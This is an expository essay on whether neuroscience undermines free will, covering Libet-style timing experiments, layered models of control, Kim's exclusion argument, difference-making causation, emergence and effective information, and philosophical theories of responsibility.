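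Gillon objects that the theory does not specify what happens after the information has spread, and proposes a model that does. Separate modules summarise the situation, put events into a story and evaluate them. The model combines their results into one conscious state, which then influences memory, readiness to act and an unconscious module that makes decisions. The conscious state is only one of the decision module's inputs. A theory can therefore give consciousness an important part in decisions even if an unconscious process makes them.

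### Awareness that comes after the act

Verschure accepts that the feeling of an urge does not start the movement in Libet's task, but he argues that late awareness influences later actions. In his account, lower layers prepare the movement, and a rapid signal lasting some 20 to 50 ms releases it. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), a companion paper, sets out five layers, from the bodily to the reflective. The conscious process receives a record of the act and the reasons for it, then compares this record with what the person intended and with social norms. The result changes how the person values similar options, and so what they do next time.

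On this view, awareness has to come late because people can't judge an act by its results until those results occur. Even if step 3 is true of every act, awareness would still shape what people do over a lifetime. Someone who snaps at a friend without thinking and regrets it may be slower to snap next week.

Verschure seems to go too far in claiming that people cannot compare an act with a norm in real time. This may be right for a wrist flick, but someone halfway through a long lie can realise that it is wrong and stop. People can also mentally rehearse an option and reject it before acting, and his own model includes such rehearsal.

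The stop-signal experiments that Kunde and colleagues review give the backward-looking role a little support. People slowed down after failing to stop for a visible signal, but not after failing to stop for a hidden one.

### One volunteer, from Monday to the report

These models can fit together in a single case. On Monday, a volunteer called Ana weighs the fee against the lost afternoon and agrees to take part in a Libet experiment on Thursday. She then turns down another invitation for the same time. On Thursday it rains and she would rather stay at home, but she wants to act on her desire to keep her word, so she goes.

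In the laboratory, she agrees to flex her right wrist whenever she feels like it. Her plan lowers the threshold for moving or, as in the stochastic accumulator, pushes activity up towards it. Either way, an ordinary fluctuation can now start a movement that it would hardly ever have started on the bus. When one does, she notices an urge at about the same time. She could still stop if she had a reason to and thought of it soon enough, but she has none, so her wrist bends and she reports where the spot was. She also realises that she has been moving very early in each trial, and decides to wait longer in the next one.

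| Question | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take part | Ana's deliberation, which ends in a distal intention | Monday |
| Which movement to make | The instructions, once she accepts them | Thursday, before the first trial |
| Roughly how long to wait | How close her plan brings her to the threshold | Before and during each trial |
| The exact moment | Noise | Just before the movement |
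| How the wrist bends | A motor intention | During the movement |
| Whether the movement goes ahead | Whether a reason to stop affects her in time | Up to the point of no return |
| What she reports | Her memory of the dial, which later events can shift | After the movement |

The dispute over the readiness potential (RP) mostly concerns the row on exact timing. If the early-decision account is right, an unconscious selection rather than noise settles the exact moment, but Ana's deliberation still settles whether she takes part. *The performance of mind* also says that the exact timing is the only thing people learn late.

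The layer that would stop the movement depends on the reason for stopping. *Intentional inhibition of human action* (Filevich, 2012) proposes that stopping by one's own choice, unlike stopping at an outside signal, is linked to representing the longer-range consequences of acting. If so, Ana would draw on her distal intentions when stopping because she had begun to doubt the experiment, but might not need them to stop at a red light.

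The rows for Monday and the instructions contain most of what Ana has reasons to care about, but the experiment measures the exact moment. Someone who thinks the brain decides first can reply that her choice on Monday also came from brain activity she was unaware of. The layers do not resolve this objection, because they describe how one decision limits another, not how the first one began.

### Neurons that carry out an earlier choice

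In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the link between an earlier choice and later activity in single neurons. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps plan movements. The two participants were paralysed in all four limbs and had electrodes in this area for a trial of brain-controlled devices. One of them had used such a device to play a virtual piano, and said "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it".

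In the first experiment, a cue told participants either to shrug a shoulder or to try to squeeze a hand. They chose when to do it and used Libet's clock to report W, the time of the urge. Activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before W, as in earlier studies, but the same pattern had first appeared right after the cue. The timing of the neurons' activity also matched the movement better than it matched W, or matched both about equally well.

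In the second experiment, one participant, N.S., chose before each cue whether to do the trial. She took part in 65 per cent of 286 trials. The cue produced activity specific to the movement when she had chosen to take part, but this activity did not appear or quickly died away when she had opted out. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the activity before W carries out the choice to take part and does not determine in advance what the person will choose.

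This is direct evidence that an earlier choice affects the activity that leads to a movement. But it comes from one person, and it does not show that her choice had to be conscious. The researchers could not detect the choice in these neurons before the cue. They think other brain areas handle it, so their recordings cannot show what led up to it. The choice to take part also does not explain why she moved when she did.

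The results are harder to reconcile with the late-decision accounts. Aflalo and colleagues found the rise in neural activity in single trials as well as in the average across trials, and think that a distinct event leading to movement occurs hundreds of milliseconds before awareness. However, every trial in the first experiment was supposed to end in a movement, so the experiment could not show how often similar activity rises and then fades.

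In a third experiment, N.S. chose freely between moving her shoulder, thumb and index finger. The neurons carried information about her next movement from around the time she made the current one. In the slower half of cases, this was at least 1.9 seconds before the next movement. She was supposed to move as soon as she decided, which suggests that the planning began before she was aware of choosing. But the researchers did not ask her when she chose, and she may have had the next movement vaguely in mind. If she did not, she had planned only to make one of the three movements, and a process she was unaware of picked which one.

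### When the layers come apart

Brain injuries can separate layers of control that normally work together. Some people with frontal-lobe damage show utilisation behaviour, in which they compulsively pick up and use whatever is near them. They can still handle the objects, but their goals come from their surroundings instead of a plan. In anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the frontal lobe on the side opposite the affected hand, the hand grabs objects against the patient's will. When researchers ask these patients to reach for one object, the affected hand is drawn towards others.

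These disorders show how much the frontal areas normally suppress, but not that conscious intentions are responsible. A patient with an anarchic hand consciously intends to keep the hand still, but it moves anyway. An intention seems to control a movement only if the right connections in the brain are intact.

People's awareness of an intention can also change while they remain able to move. Aflalo and colleagues describe patients with parietal damage who could still start movements and reported an urge to move. But they placed the urge at about the start of the movement, while other people placed it about 200 ms earlier. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* cites studies in which surgeons electrically stimulated people's brains. Stimulating a frontal area gave people an urge to make a specific movement, and stimulating a parietal area gave them a desire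 to move without any particular movement in mind. A specific urge therefore doesn't always have to come from a more general desire to move.

### A self inside the self

Putting a self at the top may start a regress. If a higher layer has to decide on the movement of Ana's wrist, that layer may need another above it, and so on. Frankfurt's hierarchy is especially open to this objection. If a first-order desire is the person's own only when a second-order volition backs it, it is hard to see what except a third-order volition could make the second-order one the person's own.

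For bodily movements, Frankfurt himself stopped the regress. Pacherie quotes his view that when people act, the purpose in their movements is a feature of how the whole system works at the time and "is not the effect of something we do". In *On Being Someone*, Ismael applies a similar idea to the self. She argues that people who complain that neuroscientists find only networks of neurons, and no "indivisible nugget of selfhood" directing them, misunderstand what kind of thing a self is, and she proposes self-governance instead. Gillon likewise thinks that the sense of a single "I" comes from a loop in which people hear their own inner speech, not from a central executive.

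These replies work if the layers have different functions. Ana's distal intention settles that she will take part, but it does not choose the moment or control her muscles, and nothing has to check it before it takes effect. The regress then ends with her deliberation, a process that weighs her reasons without a further self. However, she did not choose how that process works. Some people will think that free will requires her to have chosen this too, and adding layers cannot meet their objection.

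Ismael's ship analogy makes the answer look easier than it is, because the navigator who reads the map is already a complete person. But a computer could do the navigator's job, and the ship would still use its own position to steer. This removes the hidden self from the analogy but raises a different objection.

### Layers in simple machines

Something can have layered control without being a conscious self. A ship's autopilot has it, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner, which plans a route, avoids chairs and adjusts its wheels, with each job limiting the next. In Gillon's model, many insects and spiders also choose between competing responses and learn from the results without a conscious layer.

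Layered control is therefore not enough for a conscious self, though it may still be necessary. It is less clear what else is needed. Frankfurt would add attitudes towards one's own desires, which a vacuum cleaner seems to lack, making it what he calls a wanton. But it could have a rule that overrides its cleaning goal at night, which looks a little like a second-order preference. The arrangement of layers can't explain why this rule doesn't count, so the explanation has to involve something more, such as caring about the outcome or understanding a reason.

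Verschure lists six capacities that he thinks are jointly necessary for free will, including drives of one's own, the ability to generate alternatives and a sense of owning one's acts. He treats them as matters of degree and applies them to artificial systems as well as animals, so he would accept that a machine with all six had free will in his sense. The list gives a clear standard for comparing people with machines, but someone who doubts that such a machine would be conscious can also doubt that the six capacities explain consciousness in people.

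### Integration without awareness

Even in people, the process that integrates and limits lower-level decisions may be unconscious. In some experiments, researchers flash a signal too briefly for people to see. When the signal matches the response they are about to make, healthy people respond more slowly, because their brains automatically suppress the movement it prompts. In a patient with damage to the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), such signals made the response faster. The brain can therefore hold back some unwanted movements even when people don't consciously see the signals that prompt them.

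In global workspace theory, making information widely available is the same thing as making it conscious, so suppressing a single response would be integration on too small a scale to count as conscious. But something must still select which information spreads, and the person is not aware of that selection before it happens. Gillon's model likewise has an unconscious filter before the conscious state and an unconscious decision module after it.

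A defender of layered control could drop the word "conscious" and say that the person is the whole system of layers, most of which work outside awareness. Ana and her brain would then not be two deciders, but this wouldn't show that she consciously initiated anything, which step 6 requires. The conscious part would matter in its own right only if people had to be aware of information to integrate it in some way. Working out on a Monday whether to give up Thursday afternoon is a plausible example, but nobody has found a way to test whether a person could do it unconsciously.

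## Whether a higher-level process can be a cause

Ana agreed on a Monday to take part in an experiment on Thursday, and her decision seems to have changed what her neurons did that Thursday. But the decision also consisted of brain activity. If that activity was enough to cause everything that followed, it is unclear what the decision added. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument that applies to every mental state, whether a plan made days ahead or a last-moment wish to move.

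### The exclusion argument

Suppose Ana presses a button in a second experiment. She intends to press it, and a particular pattern of firing in her brain realises the intention. Kim's exclusion argument, applied to her, has five premises.

1. The intention is not the same thing as the firing, because a different pattern could have realised the same intention.
2. The firing guarantees the intention. Anyone whose brain was in exactly that state would have the same intention.
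3. If the press has a cause at a given moment, it has a sufficient physical cause at that moment. Here, this is the firing.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same moment, except where two independent causes would each have been enough, as when two assassins shoot the same person at once.
5. The intention and the firing are not independent in this way, because one guarantees the other.

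It follows that the firing, not the intention, causes the press. The intention only accompanies the firing. Philosophers call premise 4 the exclusion principle and express premise 2 by saying that the intention supervenes on the firing.

The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, turn this into an argument against free will by adding that an action is free only if the person's mental states cause it. They think such reasoning underlies many popular claims that neuroscience has refuted free will, including Sam Harris's claim that events in his brain chose coffee over tea for him. The argument doesn't depend on Libet's timing, because it would still apply if people became aware of their intentions well before the readiness potential (RP) began.

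*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism* (2023) explains that Kim accepted the existence of mental causes but rejected the view that they are irreducible to physical ones. In effect, he gave up premise 1 rather than conclude that intentions do nothing.

Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, uses pain to illustrate how such a reduction would work. First, one defines pain by its role, as a state that typically results from tissue damage and leads to aversive behaviour. Then scientists find the neural state that plays this role in people. A person's pain on a given occasion is then that neural state and has all its causal powers. One could try the same with Ana's intention, defining it as a state that arises from her reasons and leads her to press. The firing would then be her intention, so if the firing caused the press, her intention did. Someone who accepts Kim's argument can therefore still deny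 that Ana's brain acted instead of her.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object in *The “Supervenience Argument”* that Kim also relies on an unstated assumption about when two events are really one. A single movement of a pen can be both the writing of a name and the purchase of a house. Similarly, one event in Ana's brain might be both an intention and a pattern of firing, even though being an intention and being that pattern are different properties. Kim has to rule this out, and they think that doing so nearly assumes his conclusion.

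This seems right, but a version of the problem remains. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a soprano's high note shatters a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings plays no part in breaking it. One can likewise ask whether the event in Ana's brain led to the press because it was an intention to press, or only because of its electrical properties.

### Intentions as difference-makers

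One way to find out whether a factor mattered is to ask what would have happened without it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), build their reply to Kim on this idea. On their account, C causes E if two conditions hold:

- If C were present, E would be present.
- If C were absent, E would be absent.

Both conditions concern situations close to the actual one, for example with the same person, room and instructions. These situations include slight variations on what actually happened, so something that produces an effect only by a fluke does not count as its cause.

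The conditions rule out causes that are too specific as well as ones that are too general. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too general, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked.

The same applies to states at different levels of description. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck. But if the target had not been crimson, it would probably have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. The difference-making cause is therefore the target's redness.

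Ana's case works the same way. Suppose her brain could have been in any of four states just before the press.

| Neural state | Does Ana intend to press? | Does she press? |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (the actual state) | Yes | Yes |
| N2 | Yes | Yes |
| N3 | Yes | Yes |
| N4 | No | No |

The intention meets both conditions. Ana presses in every state in which she intends to, and does not press in the one state in which she has no such intention. N1 meets only the first condition. If her brain had not been in N1, it would most likely have been in a similar state, N2 or N3, and she would have pressed anyway. So the intention, rather than the particular neural state, makes the difference to whether she presses, even though N1 was sufficient for the press. This contradicts the exclusion principle, which says that a sufficient physical cause leaves no room for another cause.

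List and Menzies also discuss an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. They were based on average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average. This fits the idea that many fine-grained states realise one intention, but it doesn't show that all of them would have led to the same reach, which the argument requires.

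### When the particular neural state matters

The result for Ana depends on an assumption about N2 and N3. List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect would still have occurred under some small changes in how the brain realised the cause. When the relation is realisation-insensitive, the intention is a difference-making cause and its particular neural realiser is not. They also prove that the result differs under other arrangements.

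| If her brain had not been in N1 | Would she have pressed? | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| It would have been in N2 or N3 | Yes | The intention only |
| It could easily have been in N2 or N3 | No, because only N1 leads to a press | N1 only |
| It would have been in N4 | No | Both the intention and N1 |

The case in the middle row is like that of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at crimson. It would not peck at other shades of red, so "red" is too general to be the cause of its pecking. If some ways of intending to press led to a press and others did not, Ana's intention would also be too general, and the neural state would be the better explanation.

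Which row is true depends on how brains work, so analysing the word "cause" can't settle it. The answer may also differ from one action to another. For individual spikes, the first row seems the most likely, because people press buttons reliably even though their neurons probably never fire in exactly the same sequence twice.

However, a neuroscientist could cite something less specific than N1, by saying that Ana pressed because her brain was in state N1, N2 or N3. Perhaps all three raise the average firing in some area above a certain level. This broader neural state also meets both conditions. Without it, Ana would not have intended to press and would not have pressed. It is therefore as good a difference-making cause as her intention.

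This weakens the claim that the mental state is the cause and the brain state is not, since that claim holds only for brain states described in too much detail. It doesn't weaken the reply to Kim, which requires only that the intention be a cause, not the only one. Allowing both states to be causes also avoids the awkward result that a finger movement has no physical difference-making cause.

### The build-up before the intention

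Kim's exclusion argument is about whether an intention or the neural state that realises it at the same moment causes the act. Libet's finding is about brain activity that came before the intention. Answering Kim therefore does not by itself answer step 3 of the argument against free will, that an intention does not cause the act if it comes after the brain's decision.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that the RP is not a difference-making cause of the movement, partly because people can still abort the movement after the RP has begun, as players in the Berlin game did. If the RP is often present without a movement, it fails the first condition.

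List adds that the readiness potential (RP) is best understood as part of the physical machinery that carries out a voluntary action. That claim goes further than the evidence. The early activity may be part of the person's deciding, but his account of causation does not show that it is.

His reply also doesn't rule out that the early brain activity might cause both the wish to move and the movement, with the wish itself having no effect. In the same way, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and the storm that follows. The storm would probably not have come if the barometer had stayed steady, because steady readings go with fine weather, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

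List and Menzies guard against this mistake by forbidding "backtracking", or reasoning from the absence of an effect to the absence of its cause. To test whether a barometer is a cause, one imagines breaking it while leaving the air pressure alone. Testing the wish would mean removing it while leaving the earlier brain activity alone, which nobody has managed. The difference-making account therefore answers the claim that intentions cannot cause actions because neurons realise them, but it leaves open whether a late wish to flick a wrist causes the movement.

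The answer is clearer for Ana's decision on Monday. If she had decided not to take part, she would not have been in the laboratory on Thursday, even if everything before her decision had been the same.

### Making a difference and producing an effect

Kim would not accept that the examples refute him, because he thinks a cause must produce its effect, as one billiard ball pushes another. It is not enough for the effect to depend on the cause. If causation requires production, it may not matter that N2 would have led to the same press, because N1 was the state that occurred and produced the press.

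List and Menzies agree that what produces an effect can differ from what makes the difference to whether it happens. When boiling water cracks a closed flask, the particular molecules that struck the glass may have produced the crack. But if those molecules had been elsewhere, others would have cracked it, so the difference-making cause is the boiling. They argue that the difference-making notion is closer to how scientists work. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to one group and not to another. If more people recover in the first group, the researchers conclude that the drug works, without also looking for a physical process that produced the recoveries.

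They also complain that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, it includes things that aren't causes. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause.

The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute Kim. Physicists can describe a transfer of energy between two billiard balls without mentioning what would have happened otherwise, so production is not an empty notion, at least in simple cases. But it doesn't fit much of what people care about in control. If Ana vetoes a press, nothing happens, so it is hard to say what her veto produced, even though it made a difference. The experiments on if-then plans are also evidence of difference-making rather than production.

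Someone could still insist that free will requires a person to physically produce an action, not merely make a difference to whether it happens. They would then have to explain why the neural state that produces the action isn't part of the person, which again raises the question of whether the person and the brain are separate.

### Whether the intention has to be conscious

A more serious gap in the reply is that it defends mental states as causes without requiring them to be conscious. The reply is meant to answer a sceptic who says that neural processes "inaccessible" to consciousness cause people's actions, but an unconscious intention can meet both of List and Menzies's conditions.

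Their reasoning can even count against consciousness as a cause. Suppose that Ana is aware of her intention when her brain is in N1 or N2, but not when it is in N3, which realises the same intention. If her intention had not been conscious, her brain would have been in N3, and she would still have pressed because all three states lead to a press. Being conscious is then to her intention what being crimson was to the red target, an extra detail that made no difference. The reasoning that identifies the cause as the intention rather than its particular neural state also identifies it as the intention rather than the conscious intention.

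This depends on whether N3 leads to a press. If the intention would have faded without effect had she been unaware of it, then her awareness of it made a difference. It is easy to believe that an unnoticed intention would be enough for a simple press, since people act on such intentions whenever they unlock a door while thinking of something else. It is much harder to believe this about Ana's decision on Monday, although nobody has been able to test it.

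"Conscious" also has more than one meaning here. It can mean that a person can report an intention, remember it and use it in planning. This sense concerns what the intention does, so Kim could treat it like any other state that can be defined by its role. "Conscious" can also refer to how it feels to have the intention. Kim doubts that such feelings can be defined by what they do. If he is right about this and about exclusion, the feeling of wanting to press has no effects, although the intention does.

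People who find Libet's result disturbing may have either sense in mind. If the feeling turned out not to be a cause, that would matter less than it first appears to, as long as everything that lets Ana weigh her reasons and change her mind still worked. Wegner's theory that people infer that they willed an act could also be true even if their intentions caused the act.

### Weak and strong emergence

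Philosophers who defend higher-level causes often say that the mind emerges from the brain, but they disagree about what this means. Kim complains that "emergence" can mean almost anything its user likes. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, finds a "bewildering variety" of accounts, many of them incompatible. For example, some treat a whole's dependence on its parts as causation, and others treat it as realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes epistemological emergence, which concerns what people can know or predict, from ontological emergence, which concerns what exists.

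The distinction between weak and strong emergence is the most useful one for the question of free will. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and the laws that govern them, even though it may be very difficult to derive. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Someone who knew what each car was doing could derive the jam's backward movement, perhaps by running a simulation.

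A property is strongly emergent if even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to derive it. The British emergentists of the early twentieth century believed in properties of this kind. They accepted that the parts determine the whole, so an exact copy of a brain in pain would also be in pain. But they thought the link between parts and whole was a basic fact that nobody could explain in terms of the parts. They also thought emergent properties have new causal powers, which change how the parts behave.

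C. D. Broad, an early emergentist, used silver chloride as an example. He agreed that silver and chlorine completely determine its properties, but thought that nobody could deduce those properties from facts about silver and chlorine separately. In Kim's view, the early emergentists were mostly wrong about such examples from chemistry and biology. This is a reason for caution about claims that consciousness is strongly emergent, because what we can't explain now may be explained later. Kim still considers conscious feelings the best candidates for strong emergence.

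An even stronger version, which the philosopher Robert Van Gulick calls radical kind emergence, denies that the parts determine the whole. Two systems could then be identical molecule for molecule even if only one was a live mouse. Kim doubts that this should be called emergence, because if pain did not regularly occur with a particular brain state, there would be no reason to say it emerged from that state.

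List describes free will as an emergent, higher-level phenomenon and compares it to unemployment. Nobody concludes that unemployment is unreal because it isn't a concept in quantum mechanics. In another example, a passenger asks one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to go to King's Cross, and each driver goes to the right station. A physical description of the drivers' brains and cars would be unmanageably complicated and would probably miss what the two trips have in common, which is that each driver understood the request and intended to carry it out. List uses the same approach to defend alternative possibilities at the level of the agent.

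Although List's claim that such phenomena are not reducible to physical processes sounds like strong emergence, his examples require no new forces. Every neuron in a taxi driver's brain can behave just as its chemistry leads it to. For causation, weak emergence and the difference-making account together seem to give him what he needs. Strong emergence would give the conscious mind a more dramatic role, but it would also mean that neurons sometimes behave in ways that neuroscience could not predict from the neurons alone. None of the experiments on the RP provides evidence of this.

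### Downward causation

Philosophers call it downward causation when a higher-level state affects lower-level things. Any theory on which a person's plans affect their neurons involves it. The idea has sounded circular to some, as if a whole were acting on the parts that make it up, but Kim thinks many cases are ordinary. For example, a one-kilogram vase that falls from a window scatters air molecules. No part of the vase weighs a kilogram, so the whole has an effect on the molecules that none of its parts could have on its own.

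It seems stranger that a whole could affect its own parts. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry said the mind directs nerve impulses the way a rolling wheel carries its atoms along. Kim makes this less mysterious by separating two cases by their timing.

Suppose first that Ana's intention affects the neurons that realise it at the same moment they realise it. She has the intention only if a certain neuron is already firing. But if the intention makes that neuron fire, the neuron cannot have been firing already. Kim argues that this is circular and probably makes no sense.

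There is no circle if the effect comes later, because the state of the whole at one time affects the parts at another. In Kim's example, he walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, and ten seconds later all his organs are there too. Ana's decision on Monday and her neurons' activity on Thursday are related in this way.

Kim argues that the exclusion argument applies even to the later effect. Whatever realised Ana's decision on Monday was enough to cause the activity on Thursday, so the decision again seems to contribute nothing. The same reply applies. If Monday's firing had been slightly different but had realised the same decision, her neurons would still have prepared a wrist movement on Thursday, but they would not have done so if she had decided to stay at home. This kind of downward causation doesn't require her decision to interfere with the laws that govern her neurons.

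### Effective information

The difference-making account gives a yes-or-no answer and does not cover cases in which causes only make their effects more probable. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed a numerical measure that covers these cases. The measure can score a higher-level description of a system higher than a lower-level one, which they call causal emergence.

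The measure is effective information. To calculate it, one imagines setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and seeing which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the setting gives about the next state:

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once one knows the setting

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three, each with probability one third. Once in state 4, it stays there.

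- If one sets the system to each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- If one knows that the setting was 1, 2 or 3, three next states remain equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If the setting was 4, no uncertainty remains. The average is ¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0 = 1.19 bits.
- The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

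We can group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. At this level, each state always leads to itself. If we set the system to A and B equally often, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing which one we chose removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is more than the 0.81 bits at the lower level.

The grouped description leaves out which of the three states the system is in, but that detail did not help predict what would happen next. Similarly, someone who knows only that Ana intends to press might predict her behaviour more reliably than someone who follows one neuron's erratic firing.

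### How much depends on the weights

Critics, including Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee in 2022, have objected that the gain in information from discarding detail depends on how one weights the interventions. In the four-state system, for example, setting each of the four states equally often puts the system in group A three quarters of the time, while setting A and B equally often puts it there only half the time. The two scores therefore come from different imaginary experiments. Using the same weights at both levels removes the difference between the scores.

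| How often one sets each state | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each of the two groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Causal emergence in this example comes from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. It could not come from a comparison that used the same weights at both levels, because grouping states would then never increase the information. Anything we can learn from the groups we can also learn from the states that make them up.

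Equal weights also depend on how finely one divides the system. Suppose state 4 turns out to be two states, 4a and 4b, and the system moves between them at random. Groups A and B have not changed, but setting the five states equally often raises the lower-level score from 0.81 to 0.97 bits. It is hard to see why a difference that affects nothing outside state 4 should make the lower level a better causal description.

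Hoel replied to such worries in 2017 by comparing a causal system to a noisy telephone line. A suitable code lets people send more information down the line, and he suggested that a higher-level description is like such a code. This explains why some groupings are useful, but a good code makes better use of a line without adding anything to it. In the four-state system, someone working at the lower level could also get the full 1 bit by choosing better weights.

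In 2022, Hoel and Renzo Comolatti examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. The effect is therefore not unique to effective information, although measures that make the same assumption about weights could also share its faults.

In 2025, he introduced a new version of the theory, called Causal Emergence 2.0. It starts from the ideas that a cause should be sufficient and necessary for its effect, which are close to List and Menzies's two conditions. The new version divides a system's causal workings among its levels, based on what each adds that the levels below it do not, whereas the earlier one selected the level with the highest score. Later that year, Hoel and Abel Jansma extended it from a single series of levels to all the ways of grouping a system's states. This suits brains better, since more than one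 level of a brain probably matters. But scoring a whole level still requires combining many possible causes and deciding how much each should count.

The original measure can also favor a higher level only if one lower-level state can lead to several others, or several lead to the same one. If the basic laws were deterministic and no two states ever led to the same next state, the lowest level would always get the highest score. A neuron's noise may only reflect influences researchers have not measured, as Bogler and colleagues suspect about the noise in the accumulator model. In that case, the higher level's advantage might shrink as measurements improved.

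Nobody can calculate the effective information of a brain making a decision, because that would require knowing what each of the brain's possible states leads to. Even if neurons could only be on or off, 300 of them would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible joint states. Researchers can study simplified models or small sets of signals instead.

Even a reliable score would not be enough to identify a person. The four-state system scores a full bit at the higher level, though it has no wants or awareness, and a thermostat could do the same. A high score for some large-scale process in Ana's brain would show that describing the process as a whole captures a dependable causal relation. That process could be her weighing of the fee against her lost afternoon, or the one that keeps her breathing in her sleep.

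## What free will requires of a conscious choice

Even if Ana's intentions affect what she does, someone could still deny that she acts freely because her choices do not begin in consciousness. Step 6 of the argument against free will is that free will requires people to consciously initiate what they do. The main theories of free will differ in what they require of a conscious choice, so different findings about timing would count against different theories, and no such finding would count against some of them.

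### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The test for responsiveness is what would happen if the process stayed the same but the person's reasons changed. Through that process, the person must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and must be able to act on a good reason, though not necessarily every time. Ana agreed to take part in the experiment partly for the fee. The process that led her to agree seems to pass if she would have declined had there been no fee, or had her sister fallen ill.

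This test does not specify when she has to become aware of her decision. In *Reply to Comments*, Fischer and Ravizza also discuss a case in which early awareness does not help. An addict notices an irresistible urge to take a drug, knows that resisting is futile, and takes it. They agree with Harry Frankfurt that this addict is in an important sense passive, and is not responsible for taking the drug unless he is responsible for having become addicted.

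A finding about timing could still count against this kind of freedom if it showed that the brain commits to a choice before the person's reasons can affect it. If people's brains in the donation experiment had committed to the left or right key before the names of the two causes appeared, their choices could not have been responses to the causes. The results rule this out for easy choices, because people nearly always gave the money to the cause they had rated higher. Libet's students, by contrast, had no reason to flick their wrists at one moment rather than another, so the timing of the movement could not have been a response to reasons.

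Alfred Mele does not take sides on whether free will is compatible with determinism. In his 2014 book *Free*, he compares kinds of free will to grades of petrol. The regular grade is the ability to make rational, informed, conscious decisions without undue force. The next grade also requires that the person could have decided differently, given everything that had happened up to then. Both grades involve conscious decisions, so neuroscientists could in principle rule out both by showing that conscious reasoning never affects what people decide. Brain activity half a second before a wrist flick does not show this, because hardly anyone reasons about exactly when to flick a wrist.

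### Kane's hard choices

The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane thinks that free will requires some choices, but only a few, that nothing beforehand determines. His best-known example is a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to her meeting. Kane supposes that this conflict creates noise in her brain, which leaves the outcome undetermined. Because she is trying to do both, she will succeed in something she was trying to do, and for her own reasons, whichever she chooses. Choices like this shape her character, and later actions that come from that character can be free even if she could not then have done anything else.

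Kane can accept that brain activity comes before awareness of a choice, since a struggle of this kind takes time and goes on in the brain. Researchers could refute him only if they could predict the woman's choice without error from the state of her brain before the struggle began. If they predicted it a second before she was aware of making it, the struggle might already have been over. Merely good predictions would not be enough, because one option can be more likely than the other without being certain. The scanner predictions of Soon and colleagues were only slightly better than chance, and they concerned a choice between two buttons that nobody would struggle over.

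The more serious problem for Kane is luck. Two women could be exactly alike, including their brains, up to the moment of choice, and yet one stops to help while the other walks on. Nothing about either woman explains the difference, so it seems to be luck. Kane replies with the example of a man who brings his arm down on a glass table, trying to break it, when it is undetermined whether the table will break. If it does, the man can't escape blame by saying that it might not have.

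That seems right about the man, but he was trying to do only one thing. If the woman helps, her effort to help explains how she came to do so, but not why that effort succeeded and her other one failed. Kane's reply may show that she is responsible for whichever she does, but it does not seem to show that she controls which one she does.

### Sceptics who do not need Libet

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will. He traces behaviour back from the last second before an act to the person's hormones that day, their childhood, their genes and the culture of their ancestors. He considers the dispute over Libet's experiments largely irrelevant because it leaves out where the person's intention came from.

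The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny that people have the kind of control needed to truly deserve blame or punishment. In his main argument, Pereboom describes four versions of a murder that a Professor Plum commits for selfish reasons.

- In one version, neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment, and so produce his reasoning.
- In another, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
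- In a third, his community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In the last, he grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Plum is equally responsive to reasons in every version. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last version either, and that nobody in a deterministic world is. Pereboom and Caruso argue that if the world is not deterministic, what people do is partly luck, which does not give them the control they need to be responsible.

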